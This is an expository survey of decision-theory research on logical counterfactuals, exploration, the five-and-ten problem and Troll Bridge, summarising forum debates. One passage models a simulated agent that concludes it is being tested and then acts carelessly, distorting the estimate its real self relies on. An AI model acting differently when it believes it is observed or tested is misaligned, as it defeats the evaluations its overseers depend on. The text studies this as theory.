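One way to avoid dividing by zero is to make a separate prediction for each action. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen runs a separate market for each possible action and gives that action to every trader as an input. The traders gain or lose money only on their predictions for the action the agent took. Every action now has a defined forecast, but nothing corrects a false forecast that stops the agent from taking a good action. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals.

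*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later left the rewards of untaken actions undefined. Its agent considers hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent has to test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the recommended action. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total promised.

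In one example, option *a* gives a reward of 0.5, and option *b* gives 1 if the agent's program chooses *a* and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and see that the other option was better, so no such agent can choose consistently. The agent that tests hypotheses gets 0 every time it tries *b*, and learns to choose *a*. It never has to consider that *b* "would have" given 1. Its tests are still actions taken to gain information, so what they reveal can depend on whether a predictor foresees them.

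### Predictable exploration

Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) suggests making exploration predictable to everyone, so that the agent learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. Demski identifies two problems with this. First, if the agent's inductor can predict the exploration, conditional expectations for the other actions may be undefined or unreliable. Second, in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that knows the agent will cooperate can defect, so the agent learns not to cooperate.

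Demski's answer to the second problem is to explore policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate and cooperates with a probability ε higher than that estimate. An opponent that can see this has a reason to cooperate, and the agent would then learn that NicerBot is a good policy. But the inductor-based versions of CDT and EDT described above would defect against NicerBot, and a more sophisticated opponent might also defect to teach the agent to adopt an even more generous policy.

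For the first problem, Demski proposes making the decision in two stages. The agent runs its inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy uses the later prices to select an action. The early inductor's conditional expectations are defined because it can't predict the exploration, although a predictor that runs for longer can.

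In the comments, Demski says this approach solves both Agent Simulates Predictor and counterfactual mugging, but nobody knew how early the first stage should be. If it is too early, foolish beliefs determine the policy, and if it is too late, predictors can no longer foresee the choice. The early inductor also can't consider every function from later prices to actions, so someone has to select a small set of policies for it to compare.

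This kind of timing would be even harder for a proof-based agent. The agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. According to a comment on the proposal, there is probably no such moment, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger reasoner from experience, so it may well have such a moment.

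### Hiding the decision to explore

Stiennon's work on differential privacy also starts from early exploration, in which the agent decides at an early stage k whether to explore. If an action has a negligible probability at the present stage n, the agent uses its stage-k estimate of what would happen if it explored that action. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can predict the exploration, so the estimate for two-boxing is only $1,000 and the agent one-boxes.

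The early estimate is flawed because it ignores everything the agent has learned since. Stiennon adds a bonus of $1,000,000 for two-boxing if X is true. The agent knows whether X is true, but the predictor gives it a probability of one half. The agent should take both boxes exactly when X is true. The predictor therefore expects it to one-box half the time, and one-boxing is worth $500,000 when X is false. But the early estimate for two-boxing is $1,000 plus half of the bonus, or $501,000, so the agent takes both boxes even when it knows that it won't get the bonus.

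What the agent needs is its present knowledge of X combined with its earlier ignorance about exploring. Stiennon defines

Pₙ(φ | A = *a*) = Σ Pₖ(φ | A = *a*, Y = y) × Pₙ(Y = y),

where φ is any statement and the sum is over the values y of some variable Y. The early beliefs supply what follows from the action for each value of Y, and the present beliefs supply the probability of that value. If Y is simply X, two-boxing is worth $1,000 when X is false, and the agent one-boxes. When X is true, two-boxing is worth $1,501,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so the agent takes both.

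This works only if Y carries no information about the action. If X does carry such information, the agent has to combine X with random noise to produce a Y that conveys as much as possible about X and nothing about the action. Stiennon compares this to differential privacy, which releases useful information about a dataset without giving away sensitive details.

Stiennon stated a theorem that such an agent does at least as well as one that always takes the same action, but later marked the article as having "major flaws". The construction maximised how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows the action, but Stiennon said that the theorem and examples need Y to be informative to someone who doesn't. The result also depended heavily on the choice of X.

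An example shows why the measure matters. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, the agent has two actions, and Y records only whether X and the action match. Y alone reveals nothing about the action, but anyone who knows the action can use Y to recover X. By the first measure, Y is as good as X. But if the agent holds Y fixed while imagining a different action, it must also imagine that the coin landed the other way.

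### Choosing what to hold fixed

Stiennon discussed this ambiguity in *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* (2018). Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails? If you hold the coin fixed, it would still have landed tails. If you hold fixed that your guess was wrong, it would have landed heads. The second answer is silly only because we have a causal model in which guesses don't affect coins. The joint probabilities of guesses and results don't favour either answer, and a logical inductor supplies only joint probabilities. Stiennon calls each consistent choice of what to hold fixed a "thin" counterfactual, and an account that identifies the right choice a "thick" one. At that time, nobody had a thick account for mathematical facts.

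In a follow-up to the environment described above, Stiennon designed an agent that chooses between thin counterfactuals. It has access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that use the oracle. The oracle handles the circularity between the agent and its prior. In this version, O encodes two facts, E and a hidden state S that is independent of E. The agent can tell from its prior which observations mean it is exploring, but it doesn't know which observations on exploring days correspond to the same hidden state as a given observation on an ordinary day.

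For each way of matching them up, the agent evaluates an action *a* as follows:

1. It uses O to infer the hidden state S.
2. It forgets O, and with it whether it is exploring, but remembers S.
3. It calculates its expected utility given S and A = *a*. This is defined because, as far as the agent now knows, it might be exploring.

The agent adopts the matching that gives it the highest expected utility according to its prior, and uses that matching to choose its action. In the two-door example, it remembers that the prize is on the left and forgets that it isn't exploring. It can then evaluate the right door from cases where the prize was on the left and exploration forced it to go right. If a wrong matching makes an action look too good, the agent starts taking that action, and the poor results count against the matching because the prior accurately reflects what the agent does.

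Stiennon proved that this agent accurately estimates the utility of the action it takes. When it isn't exploring, the error in that estimate is at most 4√ε times the maximum utility, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the error is at most 4 per cent of the maximum utility at least 99 per cent of the time. A second theorem states that the agent gets the highest utility possible in this environment.

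The agent nevertheless refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. It forgets whether it is exploring but still updates on the hidden state, so once it knows the coin landed tails, it ignores what would have happened on heads. The optimality theorem doesn't cover this case, because utility in Stiennon's environment depends only on the hidden state and the action taken, not on what the agent would have done in another state. The environment also excludes puzzles such as Troll Bridge, where the agent is punished for exploring.

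Stiennon hoped to build the same agent with a logical inductor instead of the oracle. Traders would need a licence to bet on counterfactuals, and licensed traders would not be allowed to learn the market's price for the agent's own action.

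## The 2018 exchange on exploring with infinitesimal probability

An agent that explores with any ordinary probability will sometimes take a disastrous action. *Musings on Exploration*, an online essay, describes actions that an agent shouldn't try just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own source code with random bits. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposed giving every action a positive probability so small that the agent never actually explores. An agent that reasons about taking such an action might notice how improbable the action is and realise that it is in a counterfactual. Gurkenglas thought the agent should carry on regardless.

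### How the proposal works

In the five-and-ten problem, Gurkenglas's agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10, and p can't be 0 or 1. The lowest value it may choose is ε, an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Gurkenglas took ε from the surreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Because ε isn't zero, the agent can divide by it, so it can calculate conditional probabilities for actions it takes with probability ε. If a statement S is true in half of the cases in which it takes such an action, the conditional probability of S is (ε/2)/ε = 1/2 instead of 0/0.

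The agent looks for a proof that its utility is a particular linear function of p. The correct function is 5 + 5p. The spurious claim that the $10 pays nothing corresponds to 5 − 5p. If the agent found a proof of 5 − 5p, it would choose p = ε and expect 5 − 5ε. But the $10 pays 10, so it would get (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε. Acting on the spurious proof would make its conclusion false, rather than true as in the original problem, so a sound proof system contains no such proof.

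*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* begins with a similar observation. If an EDT agent is certain to take the $5, its estimate of the value of taking the $10 may be worthless. But this is extremely unstable, because giving any nonzero probability to taking the $10 makes the estimate correct. The essay uses this to design a version of EDT that always takes the $10. Its agent can be thought of as learning from an endless series of agents that explore less and less, which avoids the need for surreal numbers.

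The idea is less useful to an agent that has to estimate its payoffs from experience. *Musings on Exploration* points out that conditional estimates get worse as the condition gets rarer, because dividing by a small probability magnifies any error. If an action has a probability of 0.001, an error of 0.0001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1 in the result. If the probability is infinitesimal, any ordinary error becomes infinitely large. The idea also wouldn't help a logical inductor, because its misguided traders lose money only if the agent really explores.

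### Exploration or uncertainty

Gurkenglas had called ε an "inconsequential grain of uncertainty". Garrabrant replied that it was a grain of exploration, because the agent really does take the $10 with that probability. Mere uncertainty would be worse because it would be unjustified. The difference matters in the calculation above, where the agent gets more than the spurious proof predicts only because it sometimes takes the $10. If it never did, it would get exactly 5, and nothing would contradict the claim that the $10 pays 0.

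Garrabrant next objected that a real agent has no reset button, so it might explore by shutting itself off. An agent with a source of randomness could avoid this if it could simulate worlds in which the randomness had come out differently. With probability 1 − ε it would never explore in its own life, and it would learn from the simulated worlds in which it did.

Gurkenglas answered that ε had been infinitesimal all along, so events with this probability don't happen, and the agent considers them only to avoid dividing by zero. Gurkenglas then raised the problem that an agent inside the simulation might conclude that it had just made a decision of probability ε and "must therefore be in a counterfactual simulation". Gurkenglas said that it should carry on, to help the version of itself that is running the simulation. Garrabrant didn't address this advice directly in later replies, but did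 question what the simulating agent could learn from a copy that followed the advice.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* described a related way to learn from other agents' exploration. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one of size 10^999 facing the same choice, and see what happened when the smaller agent explored. Each agent would still have some chance of exploring disastrously, but few would. Someone replied that the standard version of exploration for logical inductors still requires infinitely many explorations, so an agent that can learn from others doesn't explore any less.

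### An environment that learns too

Garrabrant said that to get good results from other possible worlds, the agent has to assume that its environment doesn't also learn from them, which is "not very embedded". Gurkenglas asked why the environment shouldn't learn. Garrabrant explained that the environment might then reward or punish the agent in one world for what the agent does in another, so the agent couldn't simply ask which world is best. Counterfactual mugging has this structure, since the agent's answer on tails determines its reward on heads.

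Garrabrant also questioned whether the agent was discovering its counterfactuals. Suppose it explores only if every bit in a private, infinite random sequence is zero, and someone guarantees that the bits affect nothing else in the world. The agent can then compare "explore and take the $5" with "explore and take the $10". According to Garrabrant, this is like someone intervening from outside to change what the agent does, so whoever provides the bits has given the agent a ready-made causal counterfactual. The setup assumes the separable act that Soares and Fallenstein say an embedded agent lacks.

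Garrabrant concluded that a true source of randomness lets an agent implement CDT. Such an agent would therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends, if the predictor can't see the random bits.

### Matching pennies

Gurkenglas's agent assumes that its utility is a linear function of p, and Garrabrant gave a case where it isn't. In matching pennies, the agent and Omega each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. Omega can predict the probability p with which the agent will choose heads, but not which side it will choose. It chooses heads if p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. The agent therefore wins with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so its utility is

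U(p) = min(p, 1 − p).

This rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1/2 at p = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at p = 1, so the agent does best by choosing each side half the time. If it knows that always choosing heads and always choosing tails are both worth 0, and assumes that the value changes linearly between them, it will conclude that every mixture is worth 0 too.

Exploration can also mislead the agent. Suppose it usually chooses heads with probability 0.2, so Omega chooses heads. The agent wins whenever it tries heads and loses whenever it tries tails, which suggests that it should always choose heads. Once it does, Omega switches to tails and the agent always loses.

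Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later studied learning agents whose rewards depend on the probabilities of their actions as well as the actions themselves, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In one example, Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and Death goes to the one where he expects the traveller to be. The best policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A common type of learner takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and explores otherwise. It never mixes the two cities evenly, and Bell and colleagues proved that its policy never converges. Some other learners find the best mixture in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows their policy.

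Gurkenglas's solution to matching pennies was to treat "choose heads with probability p" as a separate action for each value of p. The agent gives a weight A(p) to each of these actions, and its utility is

U = ∫ A(p) × min(p, 1 − p) dp.

This is linear in the weights but not in p. The agent puts all but an infinitesimal part of the weight on p = 1/2.

Garrabrant replied that it still wasn't clear where to assume linearity. Private randomness makes the agent's utility linear in what it ends up choosing, but not in the probability it uses to choose. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide between always choosing heads and always choosing tails. Gurkenglas's formula gives this policy a value of 0, which is correct if Omega sees the result of the toss before it chooses. But if Omega knows only that the overall probability of heads is one half, the agent wins half the time. The agent has to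 know which situation it is in before it can use the formula, and Garrabrant said that how it tells them apart determines whether it has "logical control" over Omega's prediction. Gurkenglas's proposal assumed linearity without giving the agent a way to observe it.

Garrabrant then asked what it would mean to prove that utility is a particular linear function of p. Suppose the agent proves that p = 1/2 and U = 7.5. The function 5 + 5p fits this, but so does the constant function 7.5. If p only has one value, nothing in the world determines what U would be at other values, unless someone has already separated the agent from its environment and can replace its choice.

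### A bit that never flips

Gurkenglas answered that the agent can never prove that it will choose p = 1/2, because there is always a chance that it will explore. To make sure of this, the agent checks a "ceremonial Boltzmann Bit" before acting. The bit is permanently set to "discard the ε", but the agent treats it as having a probability ε of flipping. If the agent can rewrite its own code, it might notice that the check does nothing. Gurkenglas thought it would also notice that its counterfactual reasoning would crash without the check, and so would keep the check.

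*Musings on Exploration* takes the opposite view, that an agent would probably remove its exploration steps. One commenter disagreed, arguing much as Gurkenglas did that an agent could see that it needs these steps to reason about alternative actions, even if they never cause it to explore.

This explains why an agent might want to keep the bit, but it doesn't justify the agent's uncertainty about it. If the bit can't flip, the agent never takes the $10 and Garrabrant's first objection applies again. An agent that can inspect its own hardware could also find out that the bit is fixed. It would then know that it won't explore, which the bit was supposed to keep it from knowing.

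### The twin and the consistency checker

In Garrabrant's last example, the source of the trouble is outside the agent. An agent and its twin have the same source code, and each must choose between $5 and $10. A consistency checker gives both of them nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that it and its twin will do the same thing, so it can prove that its utility is 5 + 5p.

It can also prove something false about the value of the $10:

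1. Suppose there is a proof that both twins take the $5.
2. The agent ignores what this proves about its own choice, because there is always a chance that it will explore. It accepts what the proof establishes about its twin.
3. If its twin takes the $5, then taking the $10 fails the consistency check and pays nothing. The agent concludes that its utility is 5 − 5p.
4. It now has proofs of two different functions. Gurkenglas hadn't said what it should do in this case, so Garrabrant assumed that it takes the $5 by default.
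5. The twin reasons in the same way, so both take the $5. A proof that they do so would therefore make itself true, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

Garrabrant said that Gurkenglas's proposal relies on a boundary between agent and environment that could be drawn in the wrong place. The agent refuses to use proofs about itself, but a proof about an exact copy gives it the same information.

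Garrabrant considered two repairs. In the first, an agent that finds two functions takes an action for which they predict different results, so at least one must be wrong. This is very similar to the chicken rule, and an agent that uses the chicken rule doesn't need the rest of the proposal. The second is a proof system that can't prove what the agent will do, but Garrabrant didn't know how to build one without starting from the chicken rule. Even the chicken rule can fail if the agent's proof system isn't deductively closed, since the system might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5".

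Gurkenglas replied that each twin has its own Boltzmann Bit, so neither can prove that they will make the same choice. If both usually take the $10, they make the same choice with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². Each twin's expected utility is (1 − ε)² × 10 + ε² × 5, which is infinitesimally less than 10.

That calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the twins will get into the habit of taking the $10. If both usually take the $5, an agent that explores the $10 will almost certainly get nothing, because its twin will have taken the $5, so exploration confirms the bad habit. The agent can see the advantage of the $10 only if it assumes that its twin's probability changes along with its own. With independent bits, its utility is then 10p² + 5(1 − p)², which isn't linear in p. At p = 1/2 it is 3.75, whereas 5 + 5p gives 7.5.

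Bell and colleagues analyse the same game with smaller prizes, 2 for matching on one action and 1 for matching on the other. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal for an agent following that policy. Always taking the better action is ratifiable in this game, but so is always taking the worse one.

### Nesov on situations that may not be actual

Elsewhere in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's essay, Shmi questioned why an agent that knows what it will do should consider anything else. In Shmi's view, an agent facing the five-and-ten problem could examine its own algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and stop there, since an agent that took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov asked what the agent should do if it saw that it takes the $5. Shmi thought this would only mean that it needed a better tool for analysing algorithms.

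Nesov replied that the agent needs a response to every result the examination could produce, before it knows which result is the real one. An agent's responses also limit which results can be accurate:

| If told "you take the $5" | If told "you take the $10" | Which result can be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| takes $5 | takes $10 | either |
| takes $10 | takes $10 | only "$10" |
| takes $5 | takes $5 | only "$5" |
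| takes $10 | takes $5 | neither |

Shmi's agent does whatever it learns it will do, so it could end up with either bill. An agent that would take the $10 even after hearing "you take the $5" can't receive an accurate report that it takes the $5. Even if it never hears such a report, how it would respond to one helps determine what happens. No tool can accurately tell the agent in the last row what it will do, so a better tool isn't always the answer.

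In Nesov's view, an agent usually doesn't know that its situation is actual, or even that it is logically possible. Its reasoning still matters, because its decision may determine whether the situation is actual, or because someone in an actual situation may be predicting what it would do in this one. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* similarly compared the chicken rule to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. What an agent would do if it found a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it doesn't find one.

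### Testing the advice to carry on

Gurkenglas's agent has much better evidence about its situation than Nesov's. Suppose it initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being in a simulation that forces it to take the unlikely action. One in a million is infinitely larger than ε, so once it has taken the action, it should be practically certain that it is in the simulation. However, any other explanation with an ordinary probability, such as damaged circuits, also becomes infinitely more likely than real exploration. The agent in the cosmic-ray example paid for a reset because it thought its circuits were damaged. The query is faithful only if the agent carries on regardless of which explanation it believes.

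A constructed example shows what can happen if it doesn't. An agent has to cross a river every day. Crossing by a bridge is worth 10 if the agent takes care and 2 if it doesn't, and wading across a ford is worth 5. The agent usually takes the ford. To estimate the value of the bridge, it simulates a copy of itself crossing there. The copy notices that it has done something almost impossible, infers that this is a test, and crosses carelessly. The simulation gives a value of 2, so the real agent takes the ford. It gets 5 every day instead of 10, and because it never uses the bridge, it never finds out that the estimate is wrong. In the earlier notation, x is "I have stepped onto the bridge", f(x, 1) is "cross carelessly" and f(x, 0) is "cross with care".

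The copy doesn't have to be perfectly faithful for the agent to choose the bridge. If the copy is careless with probability c, the average value from the simulations is 10 − 8c, which is more than 5 as long as c is below 0.625.

Occasional real exploration might not correct the mistake. Suppose the agent simulates the bridge every day and really crosses it once in 100 days. When it finds itself on the bridge, it assigns a probability of 1/101 to the crossing being real. Suppose also that the effort of taking care lowers the value of a crossing by 0.1, which the values above already include, and that the agent cares only about the crossing it is making. Taking care then has an expected gain of 8/101, or about 0.079, from the chance that the crossing is real, and an expected loss of about 0.099 from the chance that it is simulated. The loss is larger, so the agent is careless even when it really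 crosses. It then gets 2, which makes its false estimate look correct.

Carrying on is rational for the copy if it cares enough about the result outside the simulation. By crossing carefully, it raises the real agent's payoff from 5 to 10. If it values each unit of that payoff at a fraction w of what the real agent would, crossing carefully is worth the effort when 5w is more than 0.1, which means w is above 0.02. An agent deliberating about its own choice will normally meet this condition.

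The advice also requires that nothing in the environment treats exploratory actions differently. Suppose a bridge-keeper charges a toll of 8 to anyone who is expected to cross. In the simulation, a careful copy crosses unexpectedly and gets 10. The real agent then switches to the bridge, but the keeper learns to expect this and the agent gets only 2. A careless copy would have got 2, so the agent would have correctly stayed with the ford. If the keeper could inspect the simulation, it might also fine the real agent for what the copy did. This is Garrabrant's problem of an environment that learns from other possible worlds. The copy would still get 10, so the simulation wouldn't reveal the fine.

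Bell and colleagues describe a realistic case of the same kind. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. This experiment may well favour careful driving. But if many such cars are on the road and other drivers know they are always careful, those drivers may cut them off more often. The cars would then take longer to arrive and lose some of the safety benefit. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning the values of single actions.

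## Whether an embedded agent has well-defined counterfactuals, 2019 to 2026

An agent can follow Gurkenglas's advice to carry on as if the premise were true only if the premise could be true. This condition is hard to meet for an embedded agent, because its act follows from its code and its circumstances. Supposing that it acts otherwise requires changing something in the world it belongs to, and anyone in the changed world who can inspect the change, including the agent, may notice it. From 2019, researchers and philosophers debated what to change and how much else has to change with it. Some doubted that there is any fact about what would have happened.

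### How far an alteration has to extend

Suppose a vase broke and the floor is wet, and we ask whether the floor would be dry if the vase hadn't broken. If we just add "the vase didn't break" to everything we know, we get a contradiction, from which anything follows. We first have to remove the fact that it broke, along with anything that implies it, such as the sound of the crash. The answer can depend on what we remove. One participant in an online discussion of the problem was happy to leave that choice to the designer.

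For an embedded agent, the facts that imply its act go back a long way. Suppose a robot is going to turn left, and we ask what would happen if it turned right. We could make the change in several places:

| What we alter | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|
| the act alone | the robot's state just before the act leads to a left turn |
| the output of its decision function | running the same code again gives "left" |
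| its code | the programmers remember writing different code |
| the whole past, or the laws of nature | no mismatch, but the robot and its world may be very different |

Causal surgery makes the change in the first row, and functional decision theory (FDT) makes the one in the second. Each additional change removes one mismatch but creates another further back, until it is no longer clear that the question is about this robot.

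A mismatch matters if someone reacts to it. If a shopkeeper in the imagined world notices a mismatch, he could burn down the imagined shop without losing the real one, just to make haggling look disastrous. A more extreme example, from Jessica Taylor, is a demon that searches for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. Nothing ever violates physics, so the demon shouldn't affect anyone's choices. But surgery makes the agent do something its physical state doesn't lead to. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent about to take the $5 would therefore calculate that taking the $10 destroys the universe, while taking the $5 looks safe because it involves no violation.

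Private random bits of the kind Garrabrant discussed would let the agent act otherwise without violating physics, but only if someone has arranged for the bits to affect nothing else. Another reply is that counterfactuals are operations on a model of the world, and that scientists successfully perform these operations whenever they assign treatments at random. The objection was that these models are good enough for experiments, but nobody has explained what they approximate or what makes one better than another.

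### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, the environment reacts to the agent's reasons for acting. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge explodes, and 0 for wading through the stream instead. Demski explains the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

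In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. This kind of agent isn't misled by spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. But here it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing pays −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
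2. The agent would cross only if PA also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. PA would then prove two different payoffs for something the agent actually does, so PA would be inconsistent.
3. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would pay −10.
4. A proof that crossing pays −10 would thus make itself true. By Löb's theorem, PA contains such a proof.

The agent finds the proof and wades through the stream. The problem is that it is certain the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the choice to wade, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

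In another version, the agent makes an outright mistake. It now uses probabilities and follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it is ever certain that it won't. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent again proves that crossing yields −10.

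An agent that weighed the risks would cross if it thought an explosion was less likely than not. If the penalty for an explosion were 0.000001 instead of 10, it would cross even when an explosion was almost certain. Demski's agent would still refuse, because it is certain that the bridge would explode.

Experience doesn't help the agent either. Demski describes an agent that uses a logical inductor and sometimes explores, and a troll that also punishes exploratory crossings. The agent may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. A simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, because it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

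One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move shouldn't reason that they would have to be insane to make it and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. They need to work out the move's consequences without assuming insanity before they can tell whether it is insane. Otherwise, their only reason for avoiding the move might be an appearance of insanity that comes entirely from their avoiding it.

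The principle behind this example seems right. The agent in the cosmic-ray case also went wrong by explaining an unusual act before working out its consequences. But in Troll Bridge the explanation affects the payoff, because the troll checks it. Demski accepts that the principle wouldn't lead the proof-based agent to cross. The principle shows only that the agent's certainty of an explosion isn't a legitimate counterfactual.

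Troll Bridge creates a dilemma for the chicken rule. Agents that follow the rule can prove that the bridge will explode, but agents without it are open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common. Loosening the connection between an agent's beliefs and logic could avoid the dilemma, because the agent wouldn't fully trust the proof. Demski finds this unprincipled, because tightening the connection would improve the agent's beliefs but worsen its decisions.

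Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) mentions an "easy" alternative, a decision theory with some separate notion of counterfactuals. An agent using such a theory can accept the proof that it won't cross safely and still deny that the bridge *would* explode if it crossed. Demski has also suggested treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, which avoids dividing by zero. Both suggestions let the agent evaluate an act that it knows it won't take, but neither determines what value it should assign to that act.

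### A robot that reads its own code

In 2020, Taylor described a robot that learns that its source code is a program, A. It believes that it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A outputs X. The robot still feels that it could have done Y. But if it had done Y, A would have had to output Y on those observations. What A outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so a world where the robot did Y is logically incoherent.

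One commenter objected that people often think about hypothetical situations without trouble, because they keep them separate from their beliefs about the real world. Taylor replied that the imagined world still contradicts itself, because anyone in it could work out from A's code that the robot does X. Taylor proposed two ways to do without such worlds.

The first is counterfactual non-realism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. On this view, the alternatives exist only because the robot is uncertain about what it will do. Before it acts, it can usefully ask what follows if it does X and what follows if it does Y. Once it knows that it did X, every statement of the form "if I did Y, then…" is trivially true, because its premise is false.

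Taylor's main worry about this view was that one agent would find it hard to judge another's choices, since what is open to one may already be settled for the other. A commenter answered that the agent who knows more is more right. That doesn't help much, because an observer who has worked out what the robot will do can derive any consequence from the option it won't take. Non-realism also leaves the robot open to spurious proofs. Taylor thought the robot would probably need the chicken rule, and would then have trouble with Troll Bridge.

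Demski asked how much a non-realist has to give up. Describing an agent as a function from observations to acts seems to assume facts about what it would do if it observed something else. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a strict non-realist whose coin landed heads would say that Omega has some way of computing a response to tails, but that no way of computing it is correct. Taylor answered that the agent's code determines the answers to such questions, so only suppositions that contradict the code are in doubt.

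### Code that depends on policy

Taylor's other proposal, which she had come to prefer, is that the code an agent finds it has depends on its whole policy. If the robot were the kind that does Y after reading its code, its code would be some program other than A, perhaps B, and the robot would have read "B". The original question is therefore mistaken, because it changes what the robot does but not what the robot read beforehand.

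This removes the contradiction and also deals with spurious proofs. Suppose a robot in the five-and-ten problem proves that program A takes the $5. It can still consider how much it would get by taking the $10, because it believes it would then have had a different program. The proof about A doesn't apply to that case, so the robot doesn't need the chicken rule. The drawback is that what an agent sees can depend on what it does later, which most models of an agent interacting with its environment rule out.

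Demski objected that this only moves the problem back a step, since the imagined code might now conflict with the process that produced the robot's code. Taylor accepted that the change would have to extend back in time. If the robot's code were B, the robot should expect to find that the programmers wrote B and that something had led them to do so. Taylor thought this chain of causes would end in different random events, initial conditions or laws of nature, or in the robot being somewhere else in the world, and would never reach a logical contradiction.

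Demski then asked whether such distant worlds help with making decisions. Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses between left, which has always given a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a version of itself that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most probable world containing such a robot may be very unlike the real one. If going right gives 100 in that world, the robot will go right in the real world and get 5.

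Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger. There are three ways to explain why a robot that aims to maximise its payoff would go right:

- going right really does maximise its payoff;
- it is maximising something else;
- it isn't a maximiser at all.

Someone who keeps the code fixed has to accept the first explanation, which is the least believable of the three when left is obviously better. Taylor's robot can use either of the other two. If it plans to go right on the hundredth turn, it should expect to discover that its code isn't that of a pure maximiser.

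Demski thought this missed the point, and described a family of "exception-selves" to show why. The *N*th one goes right if it has played at least *N* turns and has gone right on no more than one turn in *N*. Suppose their worlds have widely varying payoffs, and a tenth of the selves do better than is possible in the real world. By about *N* = 10, one of them will probably live in a very attractive world. Whenever the real robot has gone right on less than a tenth of its turns, it can imagine being this self if it goes right again. It therefore never learns to go left more than 90 per cent of the time, and its average payoff stays at or below 9.5 when it could be 10.

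Demski admitted that this was a loose argument about a theory without a definite decision procedure, but the danger is real. The robot goes right because doing so would be good news about which world it is in, even though its choice doesn't affect which world that is. Taylor noted the resemblance to the smoking lesion problem and expected the proposal to have much in common with evidential decision theory (EDT). By the end of the exchange, Demski found the idea more plausible than at first but still expected it to fail for this reason.

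A less drastic version would replace A with the kind of altered copy discussed earlier, which differs from A only in this one situation. The imagined world then stays close to the real one, and Taylor accepted this as one way to fill in the proposal. But other agents can again easily tell the copy from the original, and Taylor noted that the copy could be punished in a problem like Troll Bridge, because inserting a special case into one's own program is a "stupid" reason to cross. A more thorough alteration, however, may change the payoffs that the robot wanted to know about. Taylor agreed with another commenter that the proposal doesn't determine which alternative program to use, though she thought the choice doesn't matter in most decision problems.

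### Erasing what the agent knows

Chris Leong suggests in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) that an agent should remove knowledge instead of adding a false premise. If only one act is consistent with what the agent knows, it should imagine having forgotten some of that knowledge, until several possibilities are consistent with what remains. It can then compare these possibilities, which Leong calls "raw counterfactuals".

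Leong sees causal surgery as a convenient approximation. It describes someone who is disposed to defect until the moment of choice and then "magically" cooperates. A consistent counterfactual would also have to change the person's past, which is a lot of work and usually doesn't affect the answer. It does affect the answer in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined that past.

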